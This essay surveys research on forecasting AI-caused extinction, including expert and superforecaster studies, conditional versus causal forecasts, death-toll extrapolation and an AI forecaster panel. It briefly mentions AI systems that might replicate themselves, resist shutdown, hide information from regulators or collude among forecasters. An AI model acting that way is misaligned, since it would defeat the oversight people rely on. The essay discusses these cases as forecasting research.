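Forecasting websites have hundreds of questions about AI, but people mostly choose them because they are interesting in themselves. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tried to find questions that would be more informative about extinction. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100. They then named events, usually with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2070, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would greatly change that estimate. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the best questions.

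Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram that branches at every event and shows the probability of extinction at the end of each branch. Interviewees often described events loosely, so the researchers spent a lot of time turning these descriptions into 75 questions with exact rules for resolution. One expert wanted to know whether AI would meet the definition in Carlsmith's first step. The researchers turned this into a question about whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident it had.

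Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute judging each of the 75 questions, which let the researchers choose a smaller number for closer study. The superforecasters gave full judgments on 13 questions from the interviews and 10 popular ones from the websites Metaculus and Manifold. The table shows the three best from each source.

| Question | Source | Average share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
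| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds ineffectively | Interviews | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| By mid-2027, OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence | Websites | 0.28% |
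| Before 2030, AI passes the Turing test specified in a well-known bet | Websites | 0.27% |
| Researchers succeed in emulating a brain | Websites | 0.23% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every website question. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the website questions (*p* = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

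The comparison favored the interview questions in one respect, because the researchers had screened them partly for informativeness and had chosen the website questions for popularity. The averages also depend heavily on individuals. One superforecaster gave only a 0.5% chance that AI systems would shut many people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Half of their original estimate therefore came from cases where it happened. The question achieved 25% of the maximum value for this person, but averaged about 0.5% for the other seven. That is still above the best website question, but by much less.

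The study also included 11 experts who were worried about AI, though each judged only a few questions. They found questions about 2050 and 2070 far more informative on average (5.9% of the maximum) than questions about 2030 (0.63%). If they are right, most of the useful evidence will arrive decades from now.

The superforecasters would learn more from several signs together than from any single one. In a later survey, seven of them considered every combination of four signs. If all four appeared, their average estimate of the probability of extinction would be 10.7 times as high, and if none did, it would fall to about a third. By then their average had risen from about 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of the seven had roughly quadrupled their estimates in the months between the surveys. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether the news or the exercise itself had changed those two forecasters'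 minds.

### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried participants

The eight superforecasters had earlier taken part in a debate that Rosenberg and colleagues organized in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Nine superforecasters and two experts formed the skeptical group, and 11 experts formed the worried group. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued online and in moderated video calls, and each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

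The skeptics and the worried group estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Nobody could confirm such a collapse within a human lifetime. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the public and political reaction to the language model GPT-4, not to the skeptics' arguments.

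The participants and researchers proposed about 250 early signs and made forecasts on the most promising ones. The most useful sign for reducing disagreement was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could replicate on its own, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants they call Blake and Yael.

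| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Catastrophe, if they find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If the abilities appear, Blake and Yael will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will move closer only if the abilities don't appear. Rosenberg and colleagues weighted the two outcomes by a compromise between Blake's and Yael's probabilities, about 22%. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, one point smaller than today's. (They print 21.48, apparently because they applied a 5.35% reduction in the logarithmic measure to the gap in percentage points.)

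Even this one-point reduction in the gap comes from the compromise. Like Nadia, Yael expects her future forecasts to average out to her present one. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points if her 31.5% is the right probability for the sign, and shrinks by 1.8 points if Blake's 15% is right. So Yael and Blake can expect to agree more only because they disagree about what testers will find, and that disagreement is small.

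Skeptics with very low estimates can't consistently expect to change their minds much. Someone at 0.1% would contradict themselves if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of later being above 1%. The median skeptic would have moved to 1%, a tenfold rise, if testers found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Even at 1%, they would still be far below the worried group.

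Each group expected to learn most from whether people on its own side changed their estimates. The best early question for the skeptics was whether the tournament's superforecasters would raise their median for extinction by AI to at least 5%. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If those researchers did, the worried group's median would have fallen to 6%, while the skeptics' median would not have changed. The groups also largely agreed about which events would not affect their forecasts. Neither median would have changed if US economic growth averaged 4% until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI before releasing it.

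One of the proposed signs seems to have appeared already. The groups forecast whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems or the Collatz conjecture by 2030. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median skeptic 20%. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026 appears to meet the description, more than three years before the deadline. But both groups had said in advance that such a solution would barely change their estimates of the danger. The worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if a solution came by 2030 and 23.75% if none did, and the skeptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%.

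### What early evidence can settle

The two groups disagreed much less about the very long run. Over the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, to at least one of several bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. This list is wider than existential catastrophe, so the longer period explains only part of why the estimates were closer. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, but the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

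Early evidence can't easily settle the dispute because people disagree about timing. An uneventful 2030 would not surprise someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the twenty-fourth century, and would only slightly reassure someone who expects trouble by 2045.

Rosenberg and colleagues measured one question at a time, and several signs together could close more of the gap. There may also be a better question that nobody in the study thought of. But the median participant's own best question achieved only 5.3% of the maximum value in the worried group and 9.5% among the skeptics. Most participants in each group searched for weeks without finding a question as informative as Nadia's invented sign.

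The forecasts may not predict how people will actually change their estimates, either. Worried participants often said new AI policies would not change their estimates much, but some lowered theirs during the project because of political interest in AI. The answers also depended on how long people thought. When worried participants spent ten minutes imagining that AI had caused two escalating disasters by 2030, their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, it was 17%, below where they had started. One of them said 90% and another said 6%.

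Part of the disagreement may come from people imagining different events. When participants are asked what they would think if an AI resisted shutdown, a worried one might picture a system fighting off a government, while a skeptic might picture a program that only technically met the definition. They could give very different answers and still react the same way to the actual event. A more exact question would help, but no wording can describe every detail in advance.

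The results in 2030 will show which group was better at predicting AI over seven years. Those results are unlikely to bring the groups' extinction estimates close together unless something happens that almost everyone in the study thought improbable.

### A condition that arrived early

In one study of biological risk, a condition was met sooner than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again, assuming that AI had gained various abilities by early 2026.

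| Assumption | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The generalist forecasters gave similar results. Most participants didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025. AI had probably also gained a second ability on the list, answering long questions about biological threats.

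An expert who gave the two median answers should therefore now put the risk for 2028 at about 1.5%, unless something else has changed their mind. They must also have given the condition at most a 20% chance, because a higher chance would have put the overall risk above 0.3%. That is consistent with expecting the ability after 2030. The original 0.3% was low because it depended on a forecast about AI progress that turned out to be wrong.

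But people can be right about when a condition will be met and wrong about what follows, or the reverse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a US national commission on biotechnology, which concluded that as of late 2024 AI did not meaningfully add to the risk from information already available elsewhere. In the later trial with novices in a laboratory, virologists and superforecasters overestimated how much language models would help. The 1.5% may be too high for the same reason, but a 2028 without such an epidemic would be little evidence of that, because a year without one is only about 1.2% more likely if the annual risk is 0.3% than if it is 1.5%.

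### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal one

The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% in the last two rows of the biology table may reflect the effect of safeguards, depending on how the experts understood the question. They may have given a conditional forecast, which is the probability of a disaster in worlds where safeguards exist, or a causal forecast, which is the probability if somebody introduced safeguards and changed nothing else.

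The two can support opposite conclusions. Suppose advanced AI has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and governments regulate it strictly in 80% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the safe ones. Dangerous AI causes extinction 50% of the time without strict regulation and 30% of the time with it, while safe AI never causes extinction.

| | With regulation | Without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction in worlds where governments choose this | 20% | 2.6% |
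| Chance of extinction if every government had to do this | 6% | 10% |

The first row contains conditional forecasts, in which regulation looks disastrous because governments mostly regulate when AI is dangerous. The second row contains causal forecasts, in which regulation saves many lives. A government that relied on the first row would repeal a law that was protecting people.

Rosenberg and colleagues did not tell their participants which kind of forecast to give, but judged from the discussions that most had given the conditional kind. One worried participant said that a year of 15% economic growth would lower their estimated probability of catastrophe, because it would show that very powerful AI had existed for a year without killing everyone, not because growth would make AI safer. So we can't tell from the study whether participants thought any particular policy would help.

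*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a possible way to get from one kind of forecast to the other. If voters choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, a forecast of the economy after a Democratic victory will be gloomy even if the party does no harm. A forecaster can add the state of the economy before the election as a condition and compare the two parties with that held fixed. In the regulation example, this means comparing 30% with 50% in the worlds where AI is dangerous. Ten such yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to work through but not for an AI system. The method works only if the list of conditions includes everything that affects both the choice and the outcome, and nobody has published a test of how well it works.

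Testing causal forecasts is hard because history happens only once. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game modeled on *Civilization* in which players build rival empires. Researchers can save a game, replay it many times from the same point and see how often each outcome occurs. They can then change only one thing, such as a declaration of war, and replay it again. The replays provide correct answers for scoring AI systems' ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts.

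The game also avoids the problem of missing scorers, because a researcher can still record the result after an empire dies out. Alexander accepts that games are easier to forecast than the real world, but suggests that the differences between the three kinds of forecast might be similar in both. That is a reasonable hope for the economy or wars, but a weaker one for extinction, because the rules of *Freeciv* are fixed and people disagree about what the rules for superintelligent AI would be.

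### Probabilities for each action

Yudkowsky objects to p(doom) partly because it leaves out what people do. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that "you want action-conditional doom", and added that people with the same number may have very different models of the world. For example, Petra thinks extinction has a 10% chance whatever governments do. Quentin thinks it has an 18% chance without a treaty to limit AI and a 2% chance with one, and he puts the chance of a treaty at 50%. Both report 10%, but only Quentin has a reason to campaign for the treaty, which in his view would save 1.3 billion lives in expectation.

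Yudkowsky suggested asking people for the minimum policy they think would be necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. Replies to the post objected that this doesn't specify who would carry out the policy, and that policies change the probability of extinction without reducing it to zero. A list of probabilities, one for each realistic policy, would meet both objections. The probabilities would have to be causal forecasts, or Quentin's answers would also reflect his beliefs about when governments sign treaties. They would be even harder to check than an ordinary p(doom), since we will see the results of only the one policy the world follows.

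The economist Jason Abaluck wants to make conditional forecasts part of the law. Many existing safety plans require precautions once an AI system has shown a dangerous ability. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) argues that this may be too late. He proposes that a government agency, or an outside body working for it, run several AI forecasters with access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading laboratory. The forecasters would forecast specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming that the laboratories continued as planned.

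If the probability rose above a set level, regulators would step in, most naturally by pausing development. The pause would end once the forecast risk of resuming had stayed low enough for a fixed period. Abaluck does not choose a general threshold, but thinks a risk of extinction within a year above 10% would require immediate action.

His forecasts would be as exact as a contract on a prediction market. One example assumes that OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The forecast would be the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident then kills at least a million people by June 2029, with access to the model as a substantial cause. Because such events are rare, the forecasters would also predict more frequent ones, such as release dates, test results and small security incidents. They would have to prove themselves against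 human forecasters before regulators relied on them.

Abaluck concedes that causal forecasts would be more useful for decisions. A high conditional forecast shows that something should change, but not which change would help. He leaves that question to auditors and regulators, because the effect of a rule depends on its details. He also expects some laboratories, or the AI systems themselves, to try to hide information. To make collusion harder, he suggests using several forecasters from different developers.

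The pause would also limit what regulators could learn about the forecasters. Suppose they stop development whenever the forecast risk of a disaster passes 1%. They can check a forecast of 0.5% against what happens, because the laboratories carry on, but they can't check a forecast of 5%, because it assumed that development would continue. After many years, they might know whether the low forecasts were well calibrated, but not whether any of the pauses had been necessary. They could score high forecasts only for minor events that don't trigger a pause, such as security incidents, and would have to assume that the same skill extends to disasters.

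## Smaller disasters, expert panels and AI forecasters

People can score forecasts of smaller disasters even when the disasters happen, because there are survivors. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance each year to an AI accident that kills at least 50 people, ten years without one would count heavily against the forecast, which implies only a 2.8% chance of such a run. Researchers therefore ask about a series of rising thresholds, from a few dozen deaths to a tenth of humanity. Frequent events can test the forecasts for the lower thresholds, but using those results to judge forecasts of extinction requires a further assumption.

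### From 100,000 deaths to a billion

One common assumption is a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a death toll falls by the same factor every time the toll rises tenfold:

P(at least *x* deaths) = P(at least *x*₀ deaths) × (*x*₀ / *x*)ᵅ

A larger exponent α makes huge disasters rarer compared with small ones. A billion deaths is 10,000 times as many as 100,000, so the probability falls by a factor of 100 (the square root of 10,000) if α is 0.5, and by a factor of 10,000 if α is 1. The table starts from the biology experts' median estimate of 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people.

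| Deaths, at least | Yearly chance if α = 0.5 | Yearly chance if α = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 million | 0.095% | 0.03% |
| 10 million | 0.03% | 0.003% |
| 1 billion | 0.003% | 0.00003% |

Two forecasters could agree on the first row, and so earn identical scores on it for decades, yet still disagree by a factor of 100 about the last row.

Researchers can estimate the exponent from past disasters, but a small error in the exponent causes a large error in the estimated probability of a much larger disaster. With 25 past events and a true exponent of 0.75, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.15, which makes the estimated probability of a billion deaths wrong by a factor of about four.

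The death toll is also a poor measure for the largest disasters. A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would have almost the same toll as extinction, so a power law treats the two as almost equally likely. But such a disaster would leave 82 million people alive, and whatever killed the others might never reach them.

### Large disasters with causes of their own

Extrapolation works only if large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. When faulty software shuts down a power grid, the damage stops once somebody repairs the software, but an AI system that people couldn't switch off could keep causing damage.

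Suppose ordinary AI accidents have a 10% chance each year of killing at least 100 people, and α is 1. Their chance of killing at least a billion is then one in 100 million a year. Add a separate 0.1% chance each year that people lose control of an AI system and it kills at least a billion. This makes a disaster of that size 100,000 times as likely, but raises the chance of at least 100 deaths only from 10% to about 10.1%. That difference would equal one standard error only after around 90,000 years of accident records.

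In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' forecasts imply different exponents for different dangers. Extinction, as the tournament defined it, meant about ten times as many deaths as catastrophe. From catastrophe to extinction, the superforecasters' median probability fell by a factor of 54 for nuclear war (an exponent of 1.7) but only 5.6 for AI (an exponent of 0.75).

Small disasters can also make large ones less likely, if they frighten governments into acting. In that case, an estimate based on a long record of small disasters would overstate the risk of large ones.

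### The expert panel in mid-2026

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about small and very large disasters in the ninth wave of its LEAP survey, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The panel's experts who answered the second wave were 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts for its lowest threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about small disasters, although in 2022 they had been far more optimistic about extinction. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen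 by 2031. The experts' answers therefore imply a chance of about 16% by 2031, a forecast that researchers can soon check.

The highest threshold is the same as the 2022 tournament's definition of a catastrophe: more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The panel forecast how likely such a catastrophe would be under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table also includes the experts' forecasts without either assumption, from Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

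| Median expert's chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, rising to 15% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid. The typical expert attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. These conditional forecasts don't by themselves show that faster progress causes the extra risk, but both optimists and pessimists gave a causal reason when they wrote that rapid progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt.

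The AI experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, more than twice the panel's 5%. AI has since advanced faster than most people expected, which would tend to raise estimates, so the panel's lower figure probably comes from surveying different kinds of experts. Many of the tournament's experts had ties to effective altruism, while LEAP recruits economists and other specialists who don't work on AI risk.

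The panel's answers don't look like an extrapolation from accidents. A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity has about 16 million times the toll of an event that kills 50 people, yet the experts' probability for 2050 falls only from 62% to 2%. That implies a power-law exponent of about 0.2. With an exponent of 0.5, the chance of a catastrophe would be around 0.02%. The experts most often expected the smaller events to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and they presumably had other causes in mind for the larger ones. If so, counting infrastructure failures will do little to test the 2% estimate.

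### Why the Delphi study's figures are so much higher

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reported far more alarming numbers from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see one another's anonymous answers in between. The panel of 272 experts from 37 countries included professors, government policymakers and risk managers at banks, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Between September and November 2025, they considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one within their expertise, they divided 100 percentage points of probability among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

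Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe on average. The highest average, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5%. With pragmatic safeguards, that estimate fell to 12%, but no risk's estimate fell below 5%. LEAP's experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, about one-seventieth of the 21.5% estimate.

Much of this difference comes from the definition of catastrophe. LEAP's threshold is about 820 million deaths, while the Delphi study's was a million. With an exponent of 0.5, the lower threshold alone would make the Delphi figure about 29 times higher. In the Delphi study, a risk could also qualify by causing $100 billion in financial losses or an intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts gave false information a 12.8% chance of catastrophe, and probably few of them were considering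 only deaths.

The financial threshold is especially easy to reach. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000, whereas LEAP's low threshold, with 50 deaths, implies $2 billion per death. Saeri and colleagues had raised their financial threshold from $10 billion because some AI risks already did more damage than that every year. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and five such years would total about $100 billion, though AI is responsible for only part of that. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* describes a prediction market on an AI disaster that kills a million people or does $100 billion in damage. Traders thought this more likely than an AI disaster that kills at least 100,000 people, probably because the financial damage alone would be enough to count.

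But the threshold can't explain the whole difference. An AI-driven event that killed a million people or cost $100 billion would also have passed LEAP's lowest threshold, and LEAP's experts put the chance of any event passing that threshold by 2031 at only about 16%. The Delphi panel gave a single category of risk a higher chance by 2030. Its experts could count both intangible harms and losses that build up over several events. They also rated only their own specialties, which Saeri and colleagues suspect worried them most.

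The way researchers collected and combined the answers probably mattered too. Someone with no opinion who divides 100 points equally among five levels assigns 20% to catastrophe. The Delphi figures are means, which a few very worried people can pull upward, while LEAP's are medians. In the 2023 survey, for example, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, while their mean estimate was 16.2% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

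Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one of the 18 risks would lead to catastrophe, and it can't be calculated from the separate estimates alone. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. Saeri and colleagues warn that the risks are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap, since an AI that helped make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

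### Four AI models as a panel

In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which publishes forecasts by AI models. The first four models were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The institute chose them for their high scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI ability. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models run their own web searches each week, then submit probabilities, short explanations and their key sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

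| Event that kills at least 10% of humanity | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The AI models forecast a higher risk than the human experts do at every date. The models' forecasts imply that the risk from AI will be highest in the 2030s and 2040s, at about 0.28% a year, and then fall to about 0.13% a year for the rest of the century.

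For 2050, the forecasts ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so those two must both lie between 4.5% and 7.5%. Opus 5's forecast was therefore at least three percentage points below each of the others, and the median barely reflects it.

The models also forecast how the risk depends on AI progress. Each predicted what the highest score on the Epoch index would be in March 2027, then assumed that the score would be at the 75th percentile of its forecast. On that assumption, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Anyone will be able to check the predicted scores in March 2027, but not the factor of 1.42.

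AIRO also covers smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and AI systems that act against their users' intentions. A typical threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates one death with $2.2 million in damage. The institute can ask the models about many more thresholds and dates than a human panel would tolerate. As questions about the lower thresholds resolve, it will learn how well the models forecast the kinds of harm that occur.

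### Parity on questions that resolve

The main argument for trusting AIRO is that AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters on questions whose answers can be checked. The evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting on real events. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters still had a modest lead. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the lead had disappeared. The best system came from Cassi AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

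Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters last answered questions in 2024, mostly working alone, and the institute estimated statistically how they would do on newer ones. Looking up data helped with many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

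Good Judgment also suspects that the AI systems copy prediction markets. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current market price, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked the forecasters with enough resolved market questions as of August 11. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price they were given and 442 had done worse. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast an election, but forecasters can't do this for extinction because it has no reliable market price.

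Other evidence suggests that AI systems match professional forecasters on short-range questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July 2026 that the best AI systems would catch up with the best professionals in about six months. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reported a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best AI forecasters on the website Metaculus. However, the systems that the institute named as matching superforecasters came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, while AIRO's four models come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those four may be just as good, but to confirm it the institute would have to test them with AIRO's web searches and instructions.

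### Whether the skill extends to distant and extreme events

AIRO's models match the superforecasters' accuracy on short-range questions, but the two groups' long-range forecasts differ. The superforecasters of 2022 forecast a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and AIRO's models forecast 12.3%, almost six times as high. Four years of AI progress may explain some of the difference. But in the tournament, too, forecasters' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, so matching the superforecasters' record doesn't show that a model's 12.3% is accurate.

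Language models can estimate some unfamiliar risks well. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of simulated experts predicted how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. But the panels saw the results of many similar agents on the same tests, and there are no comparable results from catastrophes to give AIRO's models.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) also provides direct evidence that greater capability can make long-range forecasts worse. The study gave 29 models the first 12 weeks of measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, as unlabelled numbers. The models had to give a range of possible case counts for later weeks. The score was equivalent to adding up Brier scores for every possible threshold, so it penalized badly placed extremes. More capable models did better two weeks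 ahead (correlation 0.64) but worse twenty weeks ahead (−0.41).

The stronger models detected the rapid growth in cases and raised the top of their ranges to match, but the growth usually stopped. Stronger models did better on artificial data with steady growth and sudden falls, so the problem arises when accelerating growth stops. When forecasting prices in 1980s Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6 identified a currency reform as a possible end to the hyperinflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high.

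Yes-or-no questions can hide this fault. When Merrill and colleagues scored forecasts of *Freeciv* games at a single threshold, the more capable models scored better, but they scored worse on the whole range. ForecastBench has relied on yes-or-no questions, so a model could do very well on it and still exaggerate extremes. The institute planned to add questions about ranges in the fall of 2026.

A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is at the extreme end of possible harms from AI, and AI's abilities have been growing fast. If AIRO's models share this fault, their forecasts will be too high if that growth stops. Human forecasters, however, have recently made the opposite mistake, expecting AI progress to slow when it didn't. Merrill and colleagues also tested older models without web search, and telling a model what the numbers represented sometimes removed the problem. The study gives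 good reason to doubt that skill on ForecastBench carries over to this forecast, but little reason to lower the 12.3% by any particular amount.

### Whether the models repeat what they have read

AI models are trained on text that contains many human estimates of the danger from AI, and their answers may simply repeat those estimates. Kauk gave 241 models the 2023 survey's question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, which has no deadline. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the AI researchers who answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

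Kauk thinks the models' estimates are probably not independent judgments. About 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and others may have drawn on such sources without mentioning them. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, as one would expect if the models were recalling a number instead of working it out. However, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, produced higher estimates. A typical model's estimate rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. This could be because the more expensive models assess the danger better or because they have absorbed more writing by people who worry about it.

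Agreement among models that share training data is weak evidence that they are right. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of 0.5, the average of all 241 models is only about as informative as the average of two independent forecasters. Under the same assumption, AIRO's four models are equivalent to 1.6 independent forecasters.

The forecasts from AIRO's models for 2050 and 2100 are two to three times as high as the LEAP experts', so the models aren't just repeating those experts. But they could be blending the experts' forecasts with more alarming ones from elsewhere. Kauk suggests testing whether models' estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. For AIRO, researchers would also need to block such estimates from the web searches. The institute collected the first published forecasts on September 10, 2026, two days after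 Hubinger's post, when a search for the risk of extinction from AI could easily have returned the figure of 10%.

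## Whether the numbers signal group membership

AI models may repeat estimates from their training data, and people may repeat estimates they hear from colleagues and friends. Some critics suspect that people also choose or voice a p(doom) partly to show which group they belong to. If so, some of the gap between worried and unworried groups comes from this signaling rather than from disagreement about AI.

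### A shibboleth and a star sign

Some sharp critics of these numbers are themselves worried about AI. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, called the term "a shibboleth for the X-risk subculture", meaning a word insiders use to recognize one another (X-risk is short for existential risk). King wrote that many people had begun using a high p(doom) to signal membership or start a conversation, and that this corrupted discussion of the real probabilities. The evidence for this is thin. King labeled the essay "complete speculation" and recalled, but couldn't find again, a Twitter joke that too low a p(doom) could get someone barred from the effective altruists' "cuddle pile".

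Yudkowsky had spent two decades trying to stop people from trading guesses at parties about when advanced AI would arrive. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he wrote that p(doom) now filled the same psychological role and compared it to "some sort of weird astrological sign". The post also reports that Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, refused to give an interviewer a number because he thought the custom of asking for one off the cuff makes such numbers seem more important than they are.

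A rough threshold even separates the groups. *Varieties of doom* says that at some point a p(doom) above 10% came to make someone a "doomer". *Some reasons to not say doomer* objects that such a label turns a belief, which evidence can change, into part of a person's identity.

Critics in 2026 instead saw the number as an advertisement to investors and the public. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, argued that company leaders quote a chance of apocalypse and then present themselves as the only people who can prevent it. Axios noted that Anthropic's planned stock market listing could value it at $2 trillion. Drake Thomas, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that the staff really were frightened and that their posts were not part of an elaborate marketing plan.

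### Insincere, influenced or misread

These complaints mix three accusations that have different consequences.

A stated probability is insincere if the speaker doesn't believe it. For example, a researcher who privately puts the risk of extinction at 2% might say 20% because colleagues will approve. Political scientists call this an expressive response, an answer people give to show allegiance or attitude rather than to report a belief. Anyone who wants to learn about AI from this researcher needs to know the private estimate.

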